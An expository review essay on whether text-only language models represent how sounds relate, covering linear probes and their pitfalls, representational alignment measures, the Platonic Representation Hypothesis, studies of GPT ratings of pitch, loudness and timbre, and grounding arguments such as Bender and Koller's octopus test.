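# Probing for auditory representations in language models

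## Language models, audio encoders and linear probes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training adjusts its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually occur in an enormous amount of writing. A text-only language model receives no recordings or images, but the text itself contains information about sound. Writers compare thunder to cannon fire, list the harp beside the lute and rhyme "night" with "kite". Researchers test whether the model's internal representations mirror how sounds relate to one another, for example whether its vectors for "harp" and "guitar" lie close together in roughly the way that recordings of the two instruments do.

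Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, made the question testable by looking for a simple mathematical map between two sets of vectors. One set came from text-only models and represented the names of things, and the other came from separate models of sound and represented recordings of those things. A good map would be evidence that the two sets share structure, but it would not show that the language model experiences sound. Whether it would show that the model understands what a word like "harp" means is a separate dispute.

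### From a word to a vector

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. "Harp" may be a single token and "harpsichord" several. The model then looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers) per token. This vector is the token's embedding, and it is the same wherever the token occurs. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector using the other tokens in the passage. The vector a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state. "Bass" therefore has the same embedding in a sentence about fishing as in one about a band, but different final hidden states.

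A language model has no single vector for a harp, so researchers have to choose how to represent it. Ngo and Kim inserted each name into the template "the sound of …" and averaged the hidden states of the name's tokens. They preferred this bare phrase to natural sentences, whose other words would affect the result. For word2vec and GloVe, older models that consist of little more than an embedding table, they used the table's entry directly. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) kept the layers separate and took the last token's hidden state at each one. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) averaged over both tokens and layers, which gives one vector per caption. The choice can change the findings. Liao and Shi found information about pronunciation mostly in the middle layers, so measuring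 only the final layer would have understated it.

### From a recording to a vector

An audio encoder is a model that turns a clip into a vector. A digital recording is a long series of air-pressure readings, but most of the audio models in this research work from a spectrogram. To make one, software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and computes how much energy each slice has at each frequency. The spectrogram is a grid of these values, with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. A plucked harp string appears as a stack of thin horizontal lines that begin abruptly and fade, and distant thunder appears as a smear along the low frequencies.

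Self-supervised audio encoders learn from sound alone. AudioMAE, for example, trains by filling in hidden patches of spectrograms from AudioSet, a collection of about two million YouTube clips. Supervised encoders learn to predict labels that people have given to clips, such as "dog" or "aircraft". PaSST, a supervised encoder, trained on AudioSet's labels and then on those of FSD50K, a collection of about 50,000 clips. A version of AudioMAE with further training on labels allows a fairly clean comparison of the same network with and without human categories.

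The comparison bears on the difference between acoustic and auditory properties. Acoustic properties belong to the physical signal, such as its frequencies, loudness, and how fast it starts and dies away, while auditory properties concern how people perceive and categorize sound. Steady rain and applause are acoustically fairly similar because both are broadband noise, but a listener who knows the sources will categorize them differently. Ngo and Kim expect self-supervised encoders to carry more acoustic information and supervised ones more auditory information, because labels record the distinctions people considered important. They treat this as a matter of degree. Even AudioMAE, which is self-supervised, was trained on clips that people had selected as sound events, and some of those clips contain speech.

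### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe is a linear map that researchers train on frozen representations, meaning that the model itself no longer changes. The commonest use is to predict an attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute the usual method is logistic regression. The probe multiplies each coordinate of the vector h by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

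s = w · h + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a model represents words as three-number vectors, and a probe trained to detect the attribute "is a musical instrument" has weights w = (1, −1, 0) and constant b = −0.5. If "harp" has the vector (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), its score is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73. If "thunder" has the vector (0.5, 1.5, 1.0), its score is −1.5 and its probability is 0.18. The word "marimba", which was not in the training data, has the vector (1.5, 0.25, 4.0). Its score is 0.75 and its probability is 0.68, so the probe classifies it correctly. The third coordinate of "marimba" is far from that of "harp", but it doesn't affect the score because its weight is zero. A probe's score depends only on the vector's position along one direction in the space.

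To predict a quantity, such as the number of syllables in a word, researchers use ridge regression. The prediction is again w · h + b. Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, λ‖w‖², on large weights. Without the penalty, the probe could fit its training data perfectly by accident, because the vectors often have more coordinates than there are examples. Researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in the quantity that the probe accounts for. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

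A linear probe can also map one model's space onto another's. An audio vector is a list of numbers, so one can train a separate readout to predict each number from a text vector t. The weights of these readouts form the rows of a matrix W, and Wt is the predicted audio vector. To test the map, one computes Wt for a new word and checks which recordings' vectors are nearest. A stricter variant, Procrustes analysis, permits only rotations and reflections, so the map cannot stretch one space to fit the other. The contrastive probe, which Ngo and Kim mainly relied on, is less strict and uses two maps to send text and sound vectors into a common space.

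### Why accuracy above chance can mislead

A probe is trained, so some of its accuracy may come from what it learns itself rather than from what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how large that share can be. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They then created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "harp" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

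A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. A probe with one extra, non-linear layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two performed almost identically on the real task, but the non-linear probe could have done nearly as well using only the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the non-linear one. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe has exploited something spurious. This is the main reason for keeping probes linear, although the linear probe also memorised a good deal to reach 71.2% on random tags.

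Another way to prevent a probe from relying on memorized answers is to test it only on classes of sound that were left out of training, since memorizing the answer for "harp" does not help with "marimba". Ngo and Kim tested their probe this way and consider the concern about memorization largely addressed. They still ran a control with the text vectors shuffled among the names, because the overall shape of the two sets of vectors might raise the score without any real correspondence. However, a held-out class can have close relatives in the training set. In one of their splits, "bass guitar" was held out, but the probe had trained on "electric guitar" and "acoustic guitar".

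Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated inputs that depend on two underlying quantities and passed them through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. The networks differed in how well the two quantities predicted their vectors. The prediction was almost perfect for a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, but reached an R² of only about 0.2 for the random one, where the quantities made up a small part of what the vectors contained.

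How much this weakens claims about sound depends on the claim. The simulated inputs already contained the two quantities in scrambled form. The letters h-a-r-p contain nothing of the sound of a harp, so a random transformation of text should help little with a new kind of sound. But they do contain most of the word's pronunciation, so for rhyme and phonemes the most informative comparison is with an untrained model that receives the same spelling. Liao and Shi used vectors of pure noise as their control, and the probe's accuracy on rhymes fell to between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. This shows that the probe does not succeed on arbitrary input, but it does not separate what the model has learned from what the spelling supplies, because noise removes the spelling too.

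The other gap concerns correlated attributes. Klein (2026) illustrates it in *Decodability Is Not Validity* with two probes. Let T be the property of interest and N a nuisance attribute correlated with it, each either 0 or 1. The first probe's score is T, and the second's is T + 0.5N. The second score is 1 or 1.5 when T is present and 0 or 0.5 when it is absent, so both probes rank every positive case above every negative one and accuracy cannot distinguish them. However, only the second score changes when N alone changes. Klein then measured the effect in restaurant reviews, using probes for the reviewer's opinion of the service. In the training data, opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Among probes on one model with statistically tied accuracy, rewriting only the remarks about food shifted the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between a good and a bad verdict.

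Training data that broke the correlation removed much of this. Such data is hard to build for sounds. Harps and guitars, for example, sound alike, belong to one category, and appear in the same sentences, so a probe that seems to detect how they sound may instead be detecting their category.

### Decodable information and information the model uses

If a probe passes all these checks, the information is decodable, meaning that a linear map can extract it from the vectors. Testing whether the model uses that information when it produces text requires causal intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the version that Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, in which researchers find the direction that a probe reads, delete it from the hidden states, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it performs.

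The features a probe relies on can differ greatly from those that drive the model's behavior. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the hidden states into thousands of component features and ranked them separately by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's True or False answer. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a temporary fault that arises while a model trains. A direction that marked repeated names looked like a plausible cause, but subtracting it made the fault worse.

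Intervention can also mislead, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows with a two-number example. Suppose a model stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can still read y perfectly from the second copy. If the model also relied on the second copy, its behaviour does not change, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it never needed y. Jiang found such surviving copies in every case examined. The remedy is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this deletion removed 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, while deleting random directions removed less than 3%.

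An equivalent test for sound would erase the parts of the hidden states that match the audio vectors and check whether the model gets worse specifically at questions about sounds. Without such a result, a successful probe is evidence of what information the hidden states contain, but doesn't show what the model does with it.

### Comparing neighbours without a probe

One can also compare two models with no trained map at all, by asking whether they agree on which items are close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used mutual nearest-neighbour alignment for this, and Wang and colleagues later applied it to text and sound. Take n items, each with a text vector and an audio vector. For item i, list its k nearest neighbours among the text vectors, N_text(i), and among the audio vectors, N_audio(i), leaving out the item itself. Closeness is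 usually cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

alignment = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_text(i) ∩ N_audio(i)| / k

In an invented example with n = 5 and k = 2, the vectors are arrows on a flat page. In the text space, harp points at 0°, guitar at 10°, applause (which appears with the instruments in concert reviews) at 30°, thunder at 80° and rain at 90°. In the audio space, harp points at 0°, guitar at 15°, thunder at 50°, rain at 80° and applause at 90°.

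| Item | Two nearest in text | Two nearest in audio | In common | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harp | guitar, applause | guitar, thunder | guitar | 0.5 |
| guitar | harp, applause | harp, thunder | harp | 0.5 |
| thunder | rain, applause | rain, guitar | rain | 0.5 |
| rain | thunder, applause | applause, thunder | both | 1 |
| applause | guitar, harp | rain, thunder | none | 0 |

The shares add up to 2.5, and dividing by five gives an alignment of 0.5. Two unrelated models would get the same score on average, because each item has only four possible neighbours and the chance level is k/(n − 1) = 2/4. Real studies use many more items, which lowers the chance level. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, as in Huh and colleagues' comparison of images and captions, it is about 0.01, so even a small score can be far above chance.

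The score can therefore be interpreted only alongside k and n. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 between an image model and a language model with k = 10 and 1,024 items. With 15 million items, the score was 0.008. In a large collection, an item's nearest neighbours are much closer to it in each model, but they are mostly different items in the two models. The score between text and audio fell in the same way when a collection of captioned clips was enlarged to 100,000.

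As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the measure also scores only whether items have the same neighbours in both models, not how far away those neighbours are. It has no weights to train, so it cannot memorise anything, but the experimenter's choices can still inflate the score. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best pair. The best of many noisy scores will tend to exceed chance even when the models have nothing in common.

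## The case that text alone teaches a model how sounds relate

A language model may be able to learn about sound by reading because text and sound recordings can have a common cause. A microphone left out in a storm records thunder and then rain, and someone who describes the storm will probably mention both in the same paragraph. Some of the patterns in the recording should therefore turn up in the text. A reader who had never been near a storm could still work out from such descriptions that thunder is associated with rain and has little to do with harps.

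A model that only memorised sentences would do badly on new ones, so training to predict text favours representations that capture the regularities behind the sentences. Some of those regularities concern sound, such as which things are loud and which instruments play together. The claim is only that, if a model recovers enough of them, its vectors will mirror relations among sounds it has never received. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026) starts from this premise and treats it as natural to expect substantial auditory knowledge in text-only models.

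### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues gave the argument its most general form. They hypothesize that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, and compare training data to the shadows, which are all the prisoners see of the things outside.

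"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and predicting varied text involves many tasks. Larger models can also get closer to the best available representation. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which should keep large models from each finding a different complicated one.

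Most of Huh and colleagues' evidence concerns images. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it aligned with image models, though Koepke and colleagues found that such scores shrink in larger collections. For sound, Huh and colleagues cite Ngo and Kim, whose linear probe matched recordings to the names of their sources more often than chance. They infer that a language model could achieve "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without images, and that paired data might mainly make learning faster. They compare this with a question William Molyneux posed in 1688, whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. They answer that the person could not at once, but could after some visual experience.

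They also prove convergence for an idealised world. The world consists of discrete events, and every observation of an event, whether a sound or a word, is a one-to-one function of it. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. For the best such model, the dot product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

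PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur in the same short window. Suppose thunder occurs in 1% of windows, rain in 4%, and both in 0.8%. If they were independent, both would occur in 0.04% of windows, so the ratio is 20 and the PMI is about 3.0. Since each event has exactly one sound and one word, counting recordings gives the same PMI as counting words. A model of sound and a model of text would therefore learn the same geometry.

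Real descriptions do not match sounds one-to-one. "Dog" covers both a terrier's yap and a mastiff's bark, and few writers mention the hum of a refrigerator. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof fails when observations lose information. They suggest that the information two sources share then limits how closely their representations can align, and they found that more detailed captions aligned better with images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the alignment but rejects the idea that it reveals a deeper reality, noting that the one-to-one assumption already makes the statistics identical in every modality. The case about sound requires only the more modest reading described in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

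The proof has another gap when applied to sound, because PMI measures which things occur together, and those things may not sound alike. Rain sounds somewhat like applause, but it occurs with thunder, so even in the idealised world the shared geometry would put rain beside thunder. The proof tells us about similarity between sounds only where similar sounds also tend to occur together. This is plausible for the instruments of an orchestra, but much less so for rain and applause.

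### Colours, cities and chords

Colour is the best-known precedent. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words in text-only models with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances correspond to differences that people perceive. A linear map from the vectors of the language model BERT explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than it did when the colours were shuffled. The match was much weaker without a trained map. In the same set-up, the rank correlation between BERT's pairwise similarities and CIELAB's was at most 0.24 for 18 common colour words. Gurnee and Tegmark provide a precedent in geography, having used a linear probe to recover the latitude and longitude of cities from a language model's internal states.

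Later work explains how such shapes can come from word counts. Models represent the months of the year as a circle, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces this to how often two months appear together in text, which depends mostly on how far apart they are in the calendar. The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. A model could likewise learn that a marimba sounds like a xylophone from the other words that appear with each one, even though few writers state the similarity.

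Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to music. They represented 371 Bach chorales as sequences of chord symbols and counted how often each pair of the 24 major and minor chords occurred within three symbols of each other. Vectors computed from these counts formed the circle of fifths (C, G, D, A and so on), where each step is seven semitones and neighbouring keys share most of their notes. The positions matched the theory's predictions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The data contained no audio, but Bach presumably chose the chords for how they sounded in succession, and his choices left a pattern in the symbols.

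This clearly shows that symbols can carry musical structure, but chord sequences are unusually orderly. The counts stayed roughly the same when every chord moved by the same interval or when major and minor chords swapped places in a mirror image, and this symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the counts. Ordinary prose has no comparable symmetry relating sounds such as harps and thunder, so the theory doesn't predict what shape the representations of everyday sounds should take.

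### GPT models rate pairs of sounds

Researchers can also ask a model directly how similar two sounds are, without using its vectors. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. Psychologists have long collected such ratings from people, so the models' ratings could be compared with human ones. Four of the six sets of stimuli were sounds, and the other two were colours and tastes.

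Each prompt described two stimuli in text and asked for a similarity rating from 0 to 1. It also included three example pairs with their human ratings, always the same three for a given kind of stimulus. The researchers collected ten ratings per pair from each model, averaged them, and correlated the averages with the human data. For pitch, 55 people listened to pairs drawn from 25 notes spaced a semitone apart over two octaves, while the models received only the frequencies in hertz. For timbre, the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a flute playing the same note, the models received the names of 12 instruments. The human timbre data combined judgements from 1,217 people in five earlier publications.

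| Sounds | Description in the prompt | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | frequency in hertz | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | level in decibels | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | phonetic symbol | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Timbre | instrument name | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

Marjieh and colleagues estimated how high a score could reasonably be by correlating the ratings of one half of their human raters with those of the other half. The correlation was 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants, and GPT-4 came close to human agreement on both. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but its advantage over the other models was about as large for pitch as for colour, so the researchers credited better training on text. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were trained without images, and their judgments of pitch and loudness also correlated above 0.6 with people's.

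The correlations are highest where the prompt contains a number that nearly determines the answer. In the loudness test, for example, the eight tones spanned only 3.5 decibels, from 71.1 to 74.6. According to the prompts in Marjieh and colleagues' 2023 preprint, the example pairs differed by 0, 1.0 and 1.5 decibels and had similarity ratings of 1.0, 0.51 and 0.35. A program that subtracted one number from the other and gave lower ratings to larger differences would probably do very well without any information about loudness. Instrument names don't allow such a calculation. In the timbre examples, people rated the cello and flute at 0.56 but the flute and clarinet, both woodwinds, at only 0.27, so a rule based on instrument families would also have failed. Timbre, which has the weakest result, is therefore a better test of whether text teaches how sounds relate.

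### The octave

For pitch, the relationship between notes an octave apart is more informative than the overall correlation. Two notes are an octave, or 12 semitones, apart when one has twice the frequency of the other, and Western listeners tend to hear them as similar. *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026) explains that psychologists usually represent this as a helix that rises with frequency and makes one full turn per octave, so that each C lies directly above the previous one.

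Marjieh and colleagues averaged the similarity ratings for all pairs separated by the same interval. For both models and people, similarity fell as the interval grew, then jumped at exactly 12 semitones, an octave. The examples in the prompt had intervals of 4, 9 and 15 semitones, with ratings of 0.74, 0.46 and 0.20. They can explain the fall but not the jump, because none was an octave and their ratings only decrease as the interval grows, so the models must have learned the jump in training.

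The researchers then used GPT-3's similarity ratings to place the notes as points in three dimensions, with similar notes close together, and the points formed a helix with one turn per octave. They had first replaced each rating with the average for its interval, so the helix mostly shows the same decline and peak again and adds less than it seems to.

The peak could have come from memorised facts, because the test frequencies belonged to standard notes and tables listing them are common online. As a control, Marjieh and colleagues shifted the frequencies randomly by a tenth of a semitone, so that they no longer matched any table. The correlations stayed high, at 0.86 for GPT-3, 0.89 for GPT-3.5 and 0.95 for GPT-4. This makes simple lookup unlikely, but a model could still divide one frequency by the other. If 440 and 880 hertz become 442.5 and 875, the ratio is still 1.98, and introductions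 to music theory explain that a ratio of 2 is an octave and that notes an octave apart sound alike. GPT-4's explanations fit this account, as they mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons with a ratio of exactly 2.

A later result also points to written music theory as the source. *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music* (2026) reports that artificial neural networks came to treat notes an octave apart as equivalent through musical training, but not through exposure to music alone. If hearing music is not enough, a text-only model probably learned octave equivalence from people who wrote down what trained listeners hear. Someone who holds the shared-world view can reasonably accept this, since textbooks are one way that facts about sound get into text. But learning about the octave this way is much less impressive than inferring it from scattered descriptions of songs.

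### ChatGPT rates orchestral instruments

In *The language of sounds unheard*, Siedenburg and Saitis (2023) used adjectives instead of similarity ratings. In an existing dataset, 540 people had rated 24 sounds, made by eight orchestral instruments each playing a low, middle and high note, on 20 scales such as "nasal, buzzy, pinched". In February 2023, Siedenburg and Saitis gave ChatGPT the instrument names and registers and asked for the same ratings. They repeated the request in 50 separate conversations per instrument and treated each conversation as one rater.

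ChatGPT's average ratings correlated positively with people's on 12 of the scales. The correlations were strongest for "deep, thick, heavy" (0.86) and "sparkling, brilliant, bright" (0.81), which relate to pitch height and brightness, two of the most noticeable dimensions of musical sound. The other ten scales were nasal, shrill, brassy, raspy, ringing, airy, resonant, hollow, woody and watery. The ratings did not correlate reliably for smooth, projecting, percussive, pure, muted, sustained, open or focused.

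Some of these failures may be due more to the scales than to ChatGPT. The typical correlation between two human raters was only 0.20, and without a stable human average, a model has little to match. On "brassy, metallic", two human raters hardly agreed, while ChatGPT's ratings correlated at 0.72 between conversations. The word "brassy" is easy to connect with the name of a brass instrument, and a model that did so every time would be far more consistent than people listening to notes.

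Siedenburg and Saitis also examined which scales went together. Three underlying factors summarised the 20 scales in both the human and the ChatGPT ratings, but the factors differed, and the overall correlation between the two structures was −0.07, no better than chance. ChatGPT therefore matched people on many individual adjectives but did not group the adjectives as people did. This somewhat weakens the case that text alone teaches a model how sounds relate, although these are relations among descriptions and not among the sounds themselves.

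Lack of hearing may not fully explain weak results on timbre. *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?* (2025) tested four models trained on audio together with text. The best model's average correlation with human ratings of individual timbre adjectives was only 0.117. The sounds and methods differ, so one can't rank that model against ChatGPT, but training on audio did not solve the problem.

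### Leaked data and newer models

Siedenburg and Saitis raised another possibility, that GPT-3's training data included the human results. The loudness and timbre data that Marjieh and colleagues used dated from 1978 and 2018, before the model's training data ended. But such leakage can't explain the whole pattern, because the highest correlation came from the pitch data, which were new, and the lowest came from the timbre data, which were already available. Leakage also can't explain ChatGPT's instrument ratings, because its training data ended in 2021 and the human ratings came out in early 2023.

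All the models in these two studies are now old. Marjieh and colleagues added an open model, Mistral-7B, but later researchers have mostly set different tasks instead of repeating the original ones. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared people's ratings of how strongly words relate to each sense with those of models up to GPT-4o. The larger models were more than 70% accurate, but all the models differed from people more than people differed from each other, and GPT-4 did better than the newer GPT-4o. *A Rational Analysis of the Speech-to-Song Illusion* (2024) tested a written version of an illusion in which a repeated spoken phrase starts to sound sung. GPT-4 and people rated how song-like repeated sentences seemed, and their ratings correlated at 0.64. The people were also reading, so both sets of ratings most likely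 reflect the convention that lyrics repeat.

Asking models directly about sounds has given less encouraging results. *AudioBERT* (2024) tested four language models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 8B, on recognising animals from their sounds and on comparing pitches, and concluded that they lacked auditory knowledge. In *AuditoryBench++* (2025), Ok, Yoo and colleagues reported that language models often fall short on text-only questions about pitch, loudness and the sources of sounds. These findings count against the view that models easily learn such knowledge from text. They are weaker evidence about representations, because a model may fail to use information that its vectors contain.

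### From relations to sensation

Blind people offer a partial parallel to a model that cannot hear. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults give almost indistinguishable similarity judgements for visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". The evidence on deafness is less clear. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* discusses a study in which people deaf from early in life rated words as less strongly connected with hearing than hearing people did. That might mean that sound is harder to learn about from language than sight is. But participants were asked how far "you" can experience something by hearing, so they may have been reporting their own experience rather than what they knew. The parallel with deaf people is also limited because they can feel a drum vibrate, while a text-only model has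 no senses.

Even a perfect match in similarity ratings would not show which end of the scale sounds high, let alone what a high note is like to hear. Suppose a listener heard the scale upside down, with the lowest note sounding the way the highest sounds to everyone else. If similarity depends only on the size of the interval, this listener would give the same ratings as other people, with the same peak at the octave. Rating scales such as "deep, thick, heavy" do fix the direction, and ChatGPT did well on that one, but they do so by linking the name of a sound to more words.

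## The case that text alone leaves the sensory part out

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that all text has the same kind of limitation as similarity ratings, which could not reveal that a listener heard the scale upside down. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. A text-only language model receives only the forms, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

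The claim that text leaves out the sensory part of sound often comes with a more testable one, that text omits much of what hearing people know about sounds, such as which of two is louder. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model might encode every such fact and still have nothing that connects the word "harp" to the sound of a harp.

### The octopus test

In Bender and Koller's main thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A explains how to build a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say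 that in reply to similar messages. When a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus has no useful advice.

The predictions about the replies no longer hold. When Bender and Koller put a version of the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but current models give sensible advice on such questions. However good its replies, though, the octopus has never seen a coconut, so it could not pick one out from a row of objects. Similarly, a text-only model could not pick out a particular sound from a row of recordings.

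Bender and Koller also imagine a model that trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They expect it to fail because nothing in its training connects the text to the photographs. Similarly, nothing in training connects a text-only model to a self-supervised audio encoder. In Ngo and Kim's experiment, the probe provided the connection because it was trained on names paired with recordings. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from paired data, so a successful probe would not refute their argument.

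Bender and Koller would find it harder to explain a map between the two spaces that was found from the spaces' shapes alone, without paired examples. They discuss a similar case, in which models learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each. They say that if these models became as accurate as those that learn from paired sentences, accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding.

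In 1990, Stevan Harnad called the underlying worry the symbol grounding problem and illustrated it with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates the problem for the vectors inside language models. *Language writ large* holds that language models completely lack the ability to connect words to what they refer to through the senses and the body. It suggests that some of the models' apparent understanding is explained by constraints in human language itself that appear at large scale.

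### Meaning from relations among words

The main reply is that relations among words may make up much of their meaning. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, defends this position but calls it a minority opinion among the researchers closest to the question. The position draws on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a symbol's meaning comes mostly from its role in thought and inference. The phrase "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" had meaning when Pavlick wrote it, although no such baby existed. On this theory, part of the meaning of "harp" is that a harp has strings, that someone plucks them, and that the notes then fade, all of which a model could learn by reading. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, add that nobody can tell from a model's architecture whether it has such meanings, because they depend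 on how its internal states relate to one another.

Pavlick also answers those who think a word must refer to something in the world. Most people learn most names without meeting the person or thing named. Pavlick's readers have never met Jean Pavlick, the author's grandmother, but they can now refer to her because the author knew her. People who had heard harps wrote much of the text about harps, so a language model may inherit the reference of "harp" in the same way.

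This is a reasonable answer about reference, but it leaves out recognition, which matters most for sound. A reader who has learned Jean Pavlick's name still could not recognise her in a crowd. In the same way, a model could refer to harps without being able to recognise one by its sound.

Recognition might need very little extra information if the relations are right. Someone lost in the woods who learns which way north and east are can work out south and west. Pavlick describes an experiment in which her laboratory tested this idea with colours. It gave language models examples of the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, then asked them to name colours far from those shades, such as navy. The largest models did much better than chance, though far from perfectly. A single pair of notes labelled "low" and "high" would show which way the upside-down scale runs, but would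 not supply the sensation.

### Ratings of how strongly people experience words by hearing

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests how much text omits about the senses by comparing four models' ratings of several thousand English words with existing human ratings on 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or concrete a word's meaning is. Six measured how strongly people experience it through a particular sense, including hearing, and five measured how strongly they experience it through movements of a particular part of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well. The models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters, but ChatGPT kept replying on the sensory and movement scales that it had no body, so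 the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience" on those scales.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human ratings less closely on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, and least closely on the movement scales. In the study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5's median correlation with human ratings was 0.64 on the non-sensory scales and 0.35 on the sensory and movement scales together. GPT-4's medians were 0.77 and 0.57.

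The published article also tests whether a model's ratings resemble one person's as closely as another person's do. On the non-sensory scales, 16 of the 28 pairings of a model with a scale showed no detectable shortfall, compared with 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, all from GPT-4, and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

All four models fell short of human–human agreement on hearing. The table gives the gap between model–human and human–human agreement in standard deviations. A larger gap is worse, and a negative number means the model agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other.

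| Scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |

GPT-3.5 did worse on taste and smell than on hearing. For GPT-4, hearing had the largest gap of the 18 scales, and the next largest was only 0.36. Little of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was in hearing. Part of the gap may arise because the measure is relative to human agreement, and people agree unusually well about hearing.

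Xu and colleagues think that training on images accounts for much of GPT-4's advantage. GPT-4 improved more over GPT-3.5 on scales that followed the visual scale more closely in people's ratings, and this relation explained 70% of the variation in the improvements. For the change from PaLM to Gemini, it explained 26%. If Xu and colleagues are right, the small change in hearing makes sense, because pictures contain no sound.

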